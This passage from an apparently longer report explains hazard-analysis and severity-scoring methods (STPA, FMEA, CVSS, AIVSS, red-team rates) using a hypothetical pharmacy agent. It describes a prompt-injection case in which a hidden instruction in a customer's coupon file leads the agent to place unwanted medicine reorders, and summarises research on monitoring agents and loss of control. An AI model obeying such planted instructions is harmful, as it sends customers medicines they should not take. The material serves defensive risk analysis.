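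Teams can agree on a list of failures that is still incomplete. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic analyses with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Nine of the incidents were of types that the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. Hospital staff report only a small share of incidents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the occurrence ratings were. It does show that experienced professionals overlooked a failure that had happened.

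An AI team may do worse than these hospital teams because it has less experience of how its system fails. But it can read thousands of transcripts before the first meeting and use test results to replace some guesses about how often each failure occurs. Shebl and colleagues similarly recommend that teams consult audits and incident reports as well as their own experience.

Westgard cites a review of published hospital analyses in which an average FMEA took eight people and eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 staff hours. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a test at a children's hospital where staff proposed 19 topics in six months, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time. A pharmacy whose model changes every few months cannot repeat the whole analysis each time. If it has recorded which ratings depend on the model, it can review just those rows.

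Software can do some of the sorting once an AI system is running. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, using an early-stage system of agents that audited accounting documents. They prepared 120 sets of documents, planted errors in some of them, and ran the system 220 times while automatic monitors looked for problems. They adapted FMEA to rate each finding by severity, probability and exposure (how widely the effects spread and how long they last). Exposure replaced detection, which makes sense because the monitors had already detected every finding.

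Fixed rules then sent 10,210 less serious findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, who therefore read only about one finding in 43. But the monitors could not distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in the connections between the system's stages masked the difference. The severity ratings put the findings in a useful order but could not help with errors the monitors had missed.

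## Unsafe control: harm when every part works

A search for failed parts can miss harm caused by interactions between working parts. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took these cars on a ferry, the motion of the sea triggered the device. The device and the ferries both worked as intended, but nobody could drive the cars off at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

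Leveson's model of how such accidents happen is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, people and machines keep a system safe by controlling it so that it stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when their control is inadequate, even if nothing has broken. STPA is a method for finding inadequate control in advance. The pharmacy's team can work through its four steps for a single command, "reorder a repeat medicine".

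### Hazards and a diagram of control

The team first lists losses and the hazards that lead to them. Two hazards matter most for this command:

- H-1: The pharmacy sends a medicine that the customer should not take at present.
- H-2: A customer runs out of a medicine that she needs.

The team restates each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "customers must not run out of medicines they need". It also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the wrong medicine has gone out, the pharmacy must find out and warn the customer before she takes it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, without naming components in them. "The agent misreads an answer" is a cause of H-1, and a team that listed it as a hazard might overlook the other causes.

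In the second step, the team draws the system as a set of controllers that send commands down and receive feedback from below. Suppose the pharmacy now requires a pharmacist to approve every reorder of a blood thinner before it ships. The diagram would contain this information:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the agent's instructions and the pharmacists' workload | Monthly totals, complaints |
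| Approving pharmacist | Approve or reject a reorder of a blood thinner | The agent's summary of the request |
| Reviewing pharmacist | None, because the parcel has left | A sample of completed reorders |
| Agent | Reorder a repeat medicine | The customer's messages, the order record, replies from the order tool |

Each controller has a way of choosing commands and a picture of the situation that STPA calls a process model. The pharmacist's process model is what she believes about the customer and the order. A controller that reasons correctly can still give a dangerous command if its process model is wrong.

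*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, USENIX, 2024) lists four conditions for control that Leveson adopted from earlier work on cybernetics. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. Two of the pharmacy's controllers do not meet all four. The reviewing pharmacist can see a bad reorder but cannot stop it. The agent places reorders without being able to see whether a doctor has paused the medicine.

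### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The third step is to ask when each command would lead to a hazard. STPA has four forms of unsafe control action:

| Form | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not reorder epilepsy tablets when the customer has asked for them and has three days' supply left | H-2 |
| Given when unsafe | The agent reorders a blood thinner while the customer's doctor has paused it | H-1 |
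| Wrong time or order | The agent reorders before the customer has answered the health question | H-1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps a monthly standing order running after the treatment has ended | H-1 |

The last form applies only to commands that continue over time. A single reorder has no duration, so the pharmacy would leave that row empty unless it let the agent set up standing orders. The second form also covers a wrong amount, such as three months' supply when the customer should have one month's.

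Each entry must state the actual circumstances that make the command unsafe, not what the controller believes them to be. For example, an entry can say "while the customer's doctor has paused it", but not "when the agent wrongly treats the medicine as current", which describes a possible cause of the unsafe command. The team lists an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard might not work.

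Leveson and Thomas say that the four forms are provably complete, but their claim does not extend to the circumstances. The table would not lead a team to consider pregnancy, for example, unless someone on the team already knew that it mattered.

### Following one command to its cause

In the fourth step, the team looks for loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could come about. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. In the case of the blood thinner, which the doctor has paused because of an ulcer, the customer asks for all her repeat medicines. When the agent asks whether anything has changed, she writes, "No, all fine, the doctor sorted my stomach out." Under its instructions, the agent must enter either "change" or "no change" based on the customer's answer, so it enters "no change". The pharmacist sees the medicine, the dose, the date of the last order and that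 entry, but not the conversation. Everything looks in order to her, so she approves the order.

Nobody has broken a rule. The pharmacist's process model was wrong because the screen's designer gave her the agent's conclusion without the customer's words. If she had read about the stomach, she would probably have asked what was wrong with it. Microsoft's list of failures already suggested that a busy pharmacist might approve without reading, but this scenario would happen even if she read every word on her screen. The pharmacy could show her the customer's answer and add a third entry for any answer that is more than a plain no.

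In other loss scenarios, a correct command can have the wrong result. For example, the agent reorders a customer's epilepsy tablets in good time, and the order tool replies "accepted", which means only that it has received the order. But the tablets are out of stock. The agent tells the customer the tablets are on their way, so she does not try another pharmacy.

To cover security, analysts also ask at this stage whether an adversary could insert, alter, block or read the command or the feedback. The hidden instruction in the coupon is one example. It appears under the same unsafe command as the customer who honestly says no, so one analysis covers both parcels.

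### PHASE: three tests on machine learning

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three real cases to examine how well it suits AI. The first was a linear-regression model in the Netherlands that warns clinicians of late-onset sepsis in premature babies. The second was a Canadian system that sets insulin doses using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The third was storyboard artists' use of text-to-image generators. The researchers drew three diagrams for each case, covering different stages of development and use.

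The four steps carried over with few changes. Safety engineers traditionally consider deaths, damaged property and pollution, but not the loss of a patient's privacy or an artist's creativity, so the researchers added losses from studies of algorithmic harm. They also found that drawing the system boundary around the model alone was of limited use, because its developers do not control what it learns. Their diagrams therefore include the people who collect data, set requirements and use the results.

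They found three kinds of unsafe control actions: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and bad communication between teams. In the sepsis project, for example, the data team might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, even though the warning should come before anyone suspects it. A common cause in all three cases was missing feedback between teams, such as when developers train a model on data that another group collected earlier for its own reasons.

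The sepsis case also showed that a hospital rule can reverse who controls whom. A warning that clinicians may ignore is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model is controlling the clinicians and a false alarm becomes an unsafe command.

The researchers turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), written for people with no training in system safety, and tried an early draft on four graduate students. Their work is good evidence that STPA can describe machine-learning systems. It is weaker evidence that the hazards they found are the important ones, because they checked their results against the literature and with experts but not against later incidents. They say that none of the three cases involved an agent.

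### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The researchers reconstructed a generic company from public documents and do not claim that any real one works in exactly this way. They wanted to prevent loss of control, meaning that people could no longer check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to avoid serious harm.

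STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) starts from a written description of how a system is meant to work. The analyst looks for commands and duties that are assigned to nobody, and for missing feedback. The public documents described several important commands, including the one to pause or restrict the agent, without saying who gives them. They named someone who could widen the agent's use but nobody who could narrow it. They also described safeguards without saying who keeps the underlying rules up to date. A company may have assigned all these jobs internally, so the finding is about what outsiders can verify. The pharmacy could ask the same kind of question about its reorder tool, such as who may switch it off on a Sunday night.

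The STPA findings concerned delay. A correct decision to stop the agent may still come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the company's decision procedure was slow. The pharmacy's agent places 30,000 reorders a month, or about 1,000 a day. If suspending it requires two signatures that take a day to collect, about 1,000 more orders will go through after someone first notices the problem.

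FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) deals with everyday variation. The analyst describes the activities that make up the work and asks what would happen if several were at the poor end of their normal range on the same day, without any of them failing. Carlucci and colleagues found that safeguards could erode in this way over months. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent produces more work. Each change is reasonable, but the same pressures lie behind all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. A model upgrade can weaken safeguards overnight, because people adjusted the checks to the old model.

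They also found that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation along with its work tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the work independently. If the pharmacist's new screen shows the agent's "no change" above the customer's answer, she may read the answer as agreeing with it, so the customer's words should come first.

Carlucci and colleagues present this analysis as tentative. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe people at work, but the researchers had only documents describing how the work should be done. FRAM also assumes that technology varies little and that nobody is deliberately working against the safeguards. The researchers had to drop the first assumption for an AI agent. They used a language model to generate the candidate loss scenarios for the STPA. They discarded two of their FRAM patterns, one as unrealistic and the other as ordinary software quality management.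 They have not confirmed that the hazards occur in any real company.

An earlier study covers loss of control more broadly, a term people in AI safety use for anything from an AI escaping its developers to a society slowly coming to depend on AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out that STAMP already treats a safety problem as a loss of control over part of a system. They wrote prompts about how the characteristics of AI could cause trouble at each point in the control loop, from the controller's rules and process model to the sensors. They demonstrated the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

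A prompt about process models might lead the pharmacy's team to ask whether the agent could keep relying on something the customer said early in a long conversation and later corrected. Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple control loop. They leave out groups of agents, systems that change their own training, and the question of whether a model's aims match those of its developers. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both studies, so they are not independent support for STPA.

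### What it costs and what it finds

The best figures on how much work STPA takes come from Google, which first used it in 2020 and has applied it mainly to conventional software. In a pilot that Tim Falzone and John Thomas described in 2021, two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose correction at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

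In 2021, a Google program caused a significant outage while working as designed. The program reduces the computing resources reserved for a service that does not use them all. It received far too low a figure for one critical service and scheduled a cut. Engineers had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody was told about the pending cut, and it took effect. Falzone and Sloss note that engineers had given the program's calculations a lot of attention but understood its feedback less well, a weakness the pharmacist's screen shares.

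*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a flaw that Google found before it did any harm. A system for Google Maps compared each new list of closed roads with the previous list and passed on only the differences. If an instruction to close a street never took effect, the next comparison would show no difference, and the map would keep showing the street as open. The analysis took 26 engineer-hours, whereas repairing the flaw if it had been found after launch was estimated to take months.

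According to Falzone and Sloss, a typical analysis takes some engineer-weeks, and Google has found hundreds of scenarios this way. These are Google's own figures about a method it promotes. They do not include how many of the scenarios would have led to an outage, so nobody can use them to calculate how many outages an hour of STPA prevents. The judgement about the four incidents in the pilot also depends on a guess about what engineers would have done with a warning. The blog Entropic Thoughts concluded that STPA would have uncovered the problems behind an Amazon cloud outage, but its author knew about the outage before starting the analysis.

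The method is also hard to learn. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day workshop was too short to teach people to draw a useful diagram. Most people who attended a later three-day workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's diagrams typically have 10 to 15 boxes, and the hard part is deciding what to leave out. A pharmacy would probably need to hire someone with experience for its first analysis.

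Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations so far, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods such as FMEA had found, plus many more, at much lower cost. But Leveson developed STAMP, and *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas, 2026) lists Thomas as a co-developer of STPA. He also helped to assess STPA for aviation in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), which the US Federal Aviation Administration published. The comparison is still missing for AI. Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA because it lists the failures of individual components, not because they had tried it on the coding agent and found less.

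On the pharmacy's agent, the two methods would probably find different problems. The analysis of the reorder command found a problem with the pharmacist's screen, which an FMEA of the agent's own steps could easily miss. But the diagram above covers only daily operation, so it would miss the engineer who deletes unlabelled Spanish conversations from the training data, a problem that the FMEA of the development process found. A team could draw a second diagram for development, as Rismani and colleagues did, but this would take more time.

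### A list without likelihoods

STPA lists ways to reach a hazard but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so it provides only half of a risk assessment under the definition of risk used here. The pharmacy may end up with 60 scenarios but only enough engineers to address ten of them.

Leveson and Thomas defend the omission by arguing, much as Khlaaf does against FMEA, that software and people do not fail at random, so an analyst cannot assign a probability to their failures. This goes too far for an AI agent, because the pharmacy can measure how often its agent overlooks a health warning. Their argument is stronger for the pharmacist's screen, which hides the customer's words every time.

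The team can set priorities by tracing each unsafe command to the loss it could cause, and deal with injuries before wrongful refunds. This does not help it choose between two scenarios that both end in an injury. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards, because without data from inside a company any ranking would look more exact than it was. Google's engineers have to choose, and Klein and colleagues show them charting possible fixes by effort and impact. This is quick, but it depends on the same kind of judgement as a risk matrix.

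A team can still use STPA to work out what to measure. Before the analysis, the pharmacy had no reason to count how often the agent's entry left out a health detail from a customer's answer. It can now count such cases in a few thousand old conversations and use that count as the starting point for any later probability estimate.

### Two teams, two diagrams

The results also depend on the diagram, and no rule determines what belongs in it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them.

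Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely affect the results much. If a team labels a command as feedback, it will not ask in the third step what happens when the command is missing, but it will ask in the fourth step what happens when the feedback is missing. This argument is convincing for a wrong label but not for a controller that the team leaves out. The pharmacy's table has no row for the customer's doctor. If the team included the doctor as a controller, it would easily see that the command "pause the medicine" reaches the customer but never reaches the pharmacy. Without that row, the team has to think of the paused blood thinner on its own.

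Some things fit the diagram poorly, whoever draws it. In Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), an engineer who likes the system-wide view finds it problematic to model people and software alike as controllers. Rismani and colleagues add that commands and feedback poorly describe how people make decisions together. A pharmacist who is unsure about an order may ask the colleague at the next desk. That conversation is neither a command nor feedback, but it could be the pharmacy's best safeguard.

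Measuring how much the results vary for AI would require two teams to analyse the same system separately, as the two hospital teams did with FMEA. The pharmacy can run a small version of this test by asking a pharmacist and an engineer to draw the diagram independently before the team lists any unsafe commands. The pharmacist is more likely to include the doctor, while the engineer is more likely to know what "accepted" means.

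## Severity scores for AI vulnerabilities

Security teams often know of more weaknesses than they have time to fix, so they rank them by a standard severity score. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has extended CVSS to AI agents in a system called AIVSS.

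### What CVSS measures

The current version is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. An assessor fills in eleven metrics to get a base score. Five describe how the attack works, such as whether the attacker needs an account. The other six describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other system the attack reaches.

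A calculator turns the eleven entries into a number. Experts have sorted the possible combinations of entries into groups of similar severity and given each group a score, according to version 0.5 of OWASP's AIVSS. The calculator starts from the group's score and lowers it if the combination is milder than the worst in the group. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists scores up to 3.9 as low, from 4.0 as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

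The base score describes a reasonable worst case, in which the attacker knows the system well and has a working exploit. Companies can adjust it for their own defences. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3. It scores 8.7 behind a firewall, and 7.7 if there is also an intrusion prevention system.

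CVSS measures severity, not risk. FIRST excludes the number of customers affected, the money lost and threats to life or property from the scope of CVSS. Injuries are a partial exception, because human safety can count as one of the other systems an attack reaches, and a company can record a possible serious injury when it adjusts the score. But the coupon attack on the pharmacy would get the same base score whether ten or ten thousand customers downloaded the coupon.

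### Scoring the coupon attack

This is how an assessor might fill in the metrics for the instruction hidden in the coupon:

| Metric | Entry | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | The customer first saves the file on her own device, which suggests "local" |
| Attack complexity | Low | The attacker may have to get round the model's training against hidden instructions |
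| Attack requirements | None | The attack may work only on some attempts |
| Privileges required | None | Little doubt, since the publisher needs no account |
| User interaction | Active | Attaching a coupon is ordinary use, which suggests "passive" |
| Integrity of the pharmacy's system | Low | A false order for a blood thinner is serious |
| The other five damage metrics | None | The assessor may treat the ordering system as separate from the agent |

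These entries give a score of 5.1 (medium). If the assessor enters "present" for attack requirements, the score drops to 2.1 (low). If the assessor instead chooses "high" for integrity and "passive" for user interaction, it rises to 7.1 (high). An assessor could defend any of these scores.

The metrics for attack complexity and attack requirements are hard to fill in for AI vulnerabilities because FIRST wrote them with conventional defences in mind. FIRST defines complexity as high when security measures would always stop an attacker who doesn't work around them, but a model's training against hidden instructions stops only some attempts. "Attack requirements" comes closer because it covers attacks that succeed only occasionally, such as FIRST's example of an attack that depends on two processes reaching the same data in a certain order.

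Suppose the agent obeys the hidden instruction in one attempt out of five. "Present" then seems the right entry, and the attack scores 2.1. But if a thousand customers attach the coupon, about two hundred will get an unwanted parcel. CVSS has no field for the success rate or the number of customers, so the pharmacy has to estimate both separately.

The integrity metric can understate harm to people, because its "high" value requires a serious consequence for the vulnerable system. One false order could put the customer in hospital while doing little damage to the pharmacy's records.

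### How consistently people score

CVSS is supposed to give the same result whoever uses it. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 196 people who used version 3.1 in their work. Each scored four flaws from a set of eight.

One of the eight resembles the coupon attack. A victim opens a malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat, and the assessor has to decide whether the attack is local or comes over the network. About 60% chose "local", which matches the official guidance, and 40% chose "network". For a similar flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% correctly chose "network". Agreement among assessors was 0.21 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers class both scores as poor.

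Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings than they had the first time. Errors depended more on the metrics than on the assessor's experience. An assessment took about five minutes on average, and 30% of the participants had never read the official documents.

The study probably overstates the disagreement over ordinary flaws, because the researchers deliberately chose metrics and cases that experts had found troublesome. Version 4.0 has also replaced scope, one of those metrics. But Wunder and colleagues cite a 2015 study of version 2 in which most of the flaws were chosen at random, and 38% of the assessments still put a flaw in a different severity class from the official database.

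Published guidance also contains misreadings. FIRST defines user interaction as participation by someone other than the attacker. In one of OWASP's worked examples for AIVSS, an attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal through conversation. OWASP rates user interaction as "active" because the attacker has to take part in the dialogue, and the resulting CVSS score is 2.1. If nobody else takes part, FIRST's definition requires "none", which would raise the score to 6.3.

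### Ten factors and a formula

The OWASP project released version 0.8 of AIVSS in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0, then rates the agent on ten factors. Each factor gets 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. The table shows the ratings for two versions of the pharmacy's agent, one that only answers questions and one that can also issue refunds and reorder medicines.

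| Factor | What earns a full point | Answers only | Refunds and reorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live systems without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad and powerful tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural language | Prompts directly drive its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Acts on a wide range of signals from its surroundings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
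| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or permissions | 0 | 0 |
| Multiple agents | Works in a complex group of agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.5** | **4.5** |

The formula adds an uplift to the CVSS score and then allows for safeguards:

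Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed instructions exist, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 and 1. With the CVSS score of 5.1 from the coupon attack, the two agents get:

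- Answers only: 5.1 + 4.9 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 6.3 (medium)
- Refunds and reorders: 5.1 + 4.9 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 7.2 (high)

The order is right, since a misleading answer is usually less dangerous than a blood thinner sent by mail. The breakdown can also help a company choose a remedy. OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the technical flaw when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score. The pharmacy's uplift of 2.1 is not that large, but removing the agent's ability to act would still lower the score to 6.3.

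The mitigation factor is less convincing. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, but strong safeguards would bring the acting agent down to 4.9, below its CVSS score of 5.1. A safeguard that blocked every attack would also still leave two-thirds of the score (a factor of 0.67). OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and expects to revise it when companies report how well their safeguards work.

OWASP is drafting a decision tree to help teams choose what to do next about a vulnerability, which the score does not cover. The tree follows an existing method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which the answers to a few questions lead to a decision instead of a number. Staff at a pharmacy, for example, might answer whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether it can cause the wrong medicine to be sent. If both answers were yes, they would switch off reorders that day.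 OWASP intends teams to use the tree alongside the score, and it is not part of the score's formula.

### What changed after version 0.5

Version 0.5, published in 2025, averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the ten factors, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. The formula had no term for safeguards. Since then, "goal-driven planning" has been dropped from the factors and "natural language" has been added.

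Averaging had an awkward result. Because few agents have every factor in full, the average was often lower than the CVSS score alone. The change is visible in three examples that have the same CVSS entries in both versions:

| OWASP example | CVSS | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misuses its tools | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps administrator rights from an earlier session | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
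| Errors spread from one agent to others | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |

In version 0.5, a flaw could get a lower severity score because it was in a powerful agent, which defeated the scoring system's purpose. The agent's features can only raise the score in version 0.8.

The new formula moves most scores towards the top of the scale. Under CVSS alone, three of OWASP's ten example flaws are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. Under AIVSS 0.8, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, so a team with these ten flaws would have seven tied for first priority.

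### Can a score for agency be added to CVSS?

AIVSS depends on three claims: agents amplify flaws, assessors can rate the amplification, and the ratings can be combined with a CVSS score.

The first claim is true of many flaws. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. In the pharmacy, the hidden instruction matters more once the agent can place orders. But how much an agent amplifies a flaw also depends on the flaw. If a faulty web page exposes customers' order records directly, the leak is equally bad whether or not the agent can issue refunds.

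An agent's capabilities determine how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the formula adds to that score. OWASP calls these capabilities a "force multiplier", but the formula doesn't multiply the CVSS score by them. The mildest flaws gain most because they have the largest gap. In OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 gains 5.0 points, while one with a score of 9.4 and more agentic features gains 0.5.

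The amplification is hard to rate, even on a three-point scale. All ten factors have equal weight, so giving the pharmacy's agent a long-term memory for customers' preferred languages would add as much as widening its access from a few approved tools to the whole ordering system. Non-determinism is a particular problem because an attack that works only sometimes can get a lower CVSS score for its "attack requirements", while the same unpredictability raises the uplift.

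There seems to be no published test of whether different assessors give the same AIVSS ratings. In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten risk categories. They ranked the manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe, although the example for that category has the lowest AIVSS score, 7.1. The comparison is rough because the score is for one fairly mild scenario, while the contributors ranked the whole category. The survey also measured opinions about severity, not whether assessors agree when they use the formula.

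The third claim has the weakest support. The factor ratings are ordinal, like the scores in a risk matrix, and nobody has shown that a one-step increase in autonomy is equivalent to a one-step increase in opacity. OWASP acknowledges that equal differences between AIVSS scores do not represent equal differences in harm, and tells assessors not to average scores across findings. Yet within each finding, the formula adds the ten factor ratings and combines the sum with a CVSS score.

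This matters most near the edge of a severity band. OWASP says that a team should ignore the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 but act on the one between 6.8 and 7.2, because it crosses from medium to high. The pharmacy's acting agent scores 7.2, but it would score 6.8 if a second assessor rated two of its ten factors half a point lower.

Adding the two parts can also count the same fact twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS entries for damage are high partly because the agent can run code and is connected to internal development tools. The agent then gets a full point for its tools and another for its links to other agents in the development pipeline. The pharmacy's assessor could likewise count the reorder tool in both parts by raising the integrity entry to "high" because the agent can reorder medicines. This would raise the CVSS score to 6.9 and the AIVSS score to 8.3. A team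 could avoid this by setting the CVSS entries for a version of the agent without tools, but then the score would no longer follow the CVSS rules for the system the team actually runs.

### CORTEX, a score built from incidents

An assessor cannot fill in the CVSS fields for an attacker's privileges and methods when a harm has no attacker, as with the missed warnings in Spanish.

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 reported AI incidents into 29 types of failure, which include discriminatory outcomes and false outputs as well as attacks. Each type gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, and an impact from 1 to 5. A curve converts the product of the two into a number between 0 and 1. The final score is a weighted sum of this number and five others, for the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical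 exposure, public reach and the risk left after safeguards.

For a general-purpose public chatbot, CORTEX scores prompt injection at 0.756 and discriminatory outcomes at 0.770, the highest of all. Including discriminatory outcomes is an advantage over AIVSS, because a team using CORTEX would at least have a row for discrimination against the pharmacy's Spanish-speaking customers.

Addition is a problem here too, because two groups with a likelihood of 0 still score 0.438 from the other five numbers. Those numbers add the same amount to every group in the table, so they don't affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on likelihood times impact, as in an ordinary risk matrix, and the likelihoods come from voluntary reports.

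Muhammad and colleagues also run a simulation 10,000 times to show how uncertain a score is. In their example, likelihood and impact vary by only 10% either way, which is a very narrow range for a likelihood based on incident reports. The score may therefore look more certain than it is.

### The case for one number

In the survey of users by Wunder and colleagues, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. A team with 300 open findings can't run a simulation or a full hazard analysis for each one. Ranking them by a rough score that takes five minutes is probably better than fixing them in the order they arrived.

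This is a good reason to use a score for the first sorting of security flaws, but not to use the same list to decide how much to spend on safety, since the missed Spanish warnings would never appear on it. It also doesn't require a separate score for agents. The pharmacy could sort its flaws by CVSS band and then ask whether each one can lead to a refund or a parcel that nobody has approved. That would move the coupon attack to the top of the medium flaws without adding anything to its score.

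If the pharmacy does use AIVSS, it should keep the individual entries with each score. An engineer learns little from a score of 7.2 alone, but can see what to change from entries such as "medium flaw, acts without approval, can reorder medicines". A second assessor can also check each entry. Two people should score the first dozen flaws separately and compare their entries before anyone relies on the ranking.

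## What red-team results say about likelihood

The pharmacy has to test how often an attack works, because a severity score does not record that. The usual approach is red teaming, a term that means different things in IT security and in AI.

In IT security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its staff and defences can detect and withstand it. The pharmacy might hire testers to log in one night with a pharmacist's password and start downloading order records. If nobody notices until morning, the pharmacy learns about its alarms and night staff as well as its software.

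In AI, red teaming usually means trying to make a model or agent produce harmful behaviour, which the developers then try to train out. Khlaaf objects to this use of the term, arguing that such tests explore what harm a model might do but don't measure how ready it is to resist an attacker. She would call them boundary or stress testing, engineers' terms for trying extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown failures. She also warns that borrowed security terms can create a false sense of assurance. A manager who hears that a red team has tested the agent may assume that the pharmacy would notice a real attack, even if the testers never tested that.

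The two activities have become more alike since Khlaaf wrote this in 2023, because testers now attack whole agents, including their tools and the people who approve their actions. But the evidence still differs. An IT exercise usually has one outcome or a few, while AI testers can repeat an attempt thousands of times and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour they are testing for. An assessor needs several other facts before using this rate as a likelihood.

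### From a finding to a frequency

Suppose a tester reports that a hidden instruction in an attachment made the pharmacy's agent reorder a medicine. One success proves only that this can happen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept such an "existence proof" as a proper aim of red teaming, since it can reveal problems that nobody had thought of. To estimate how often the problem will occur, the pharmacy has to record more:

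| Item | Pharmacy's entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent places a reorder before the customer has answered the health question |
| Tester's effort and access | One attempt per conversation, from an ordinary customer account |
| Grader | A program that compares the time of the order with the time of the answer |
| Success rate | 40 of 200 attempts, or 20% (95% interval: 15% to 26%) |
| Exposure | About 50 customers a month attach a file with such an instruction |

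Multiplying the last two rows gives about 10 unwanted reorders a month, or 120 a year. The team can enter this frequency in its risk assessment, but it needs further estimates to work out how many injuries the reorders would cause.

The interval covers only chance variation in the 200 attempts, and it changes the result by just a few reorders either way. The exposure is much less certain. If the number of customers could be anywhere from 10 to 200, the pharmacy should expect between 2 and 40 unwanted reorders a month. Another thousand attempts on the agent would hardly narrow that range, but reviewing a month of attachments would help much more.

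The 20% applies only to attacks made with similar effort and access to the tester's. A tester who can read the agent's instructions and has a week to study them will probably succeed more often than one with a single try, and a criminal may have more time than either.

The 20% is also a rate per attack, and most customers don't attack the agent. To find out how often the agent fails these customers, the pharmacy needs test conversations that resemble real ones in subject, language and length.

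### No failures in 1,000 tests

Suppose the pharmacy tests the agent on 1,000 representative conversations and finds no dangerous mistakes. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that 1,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

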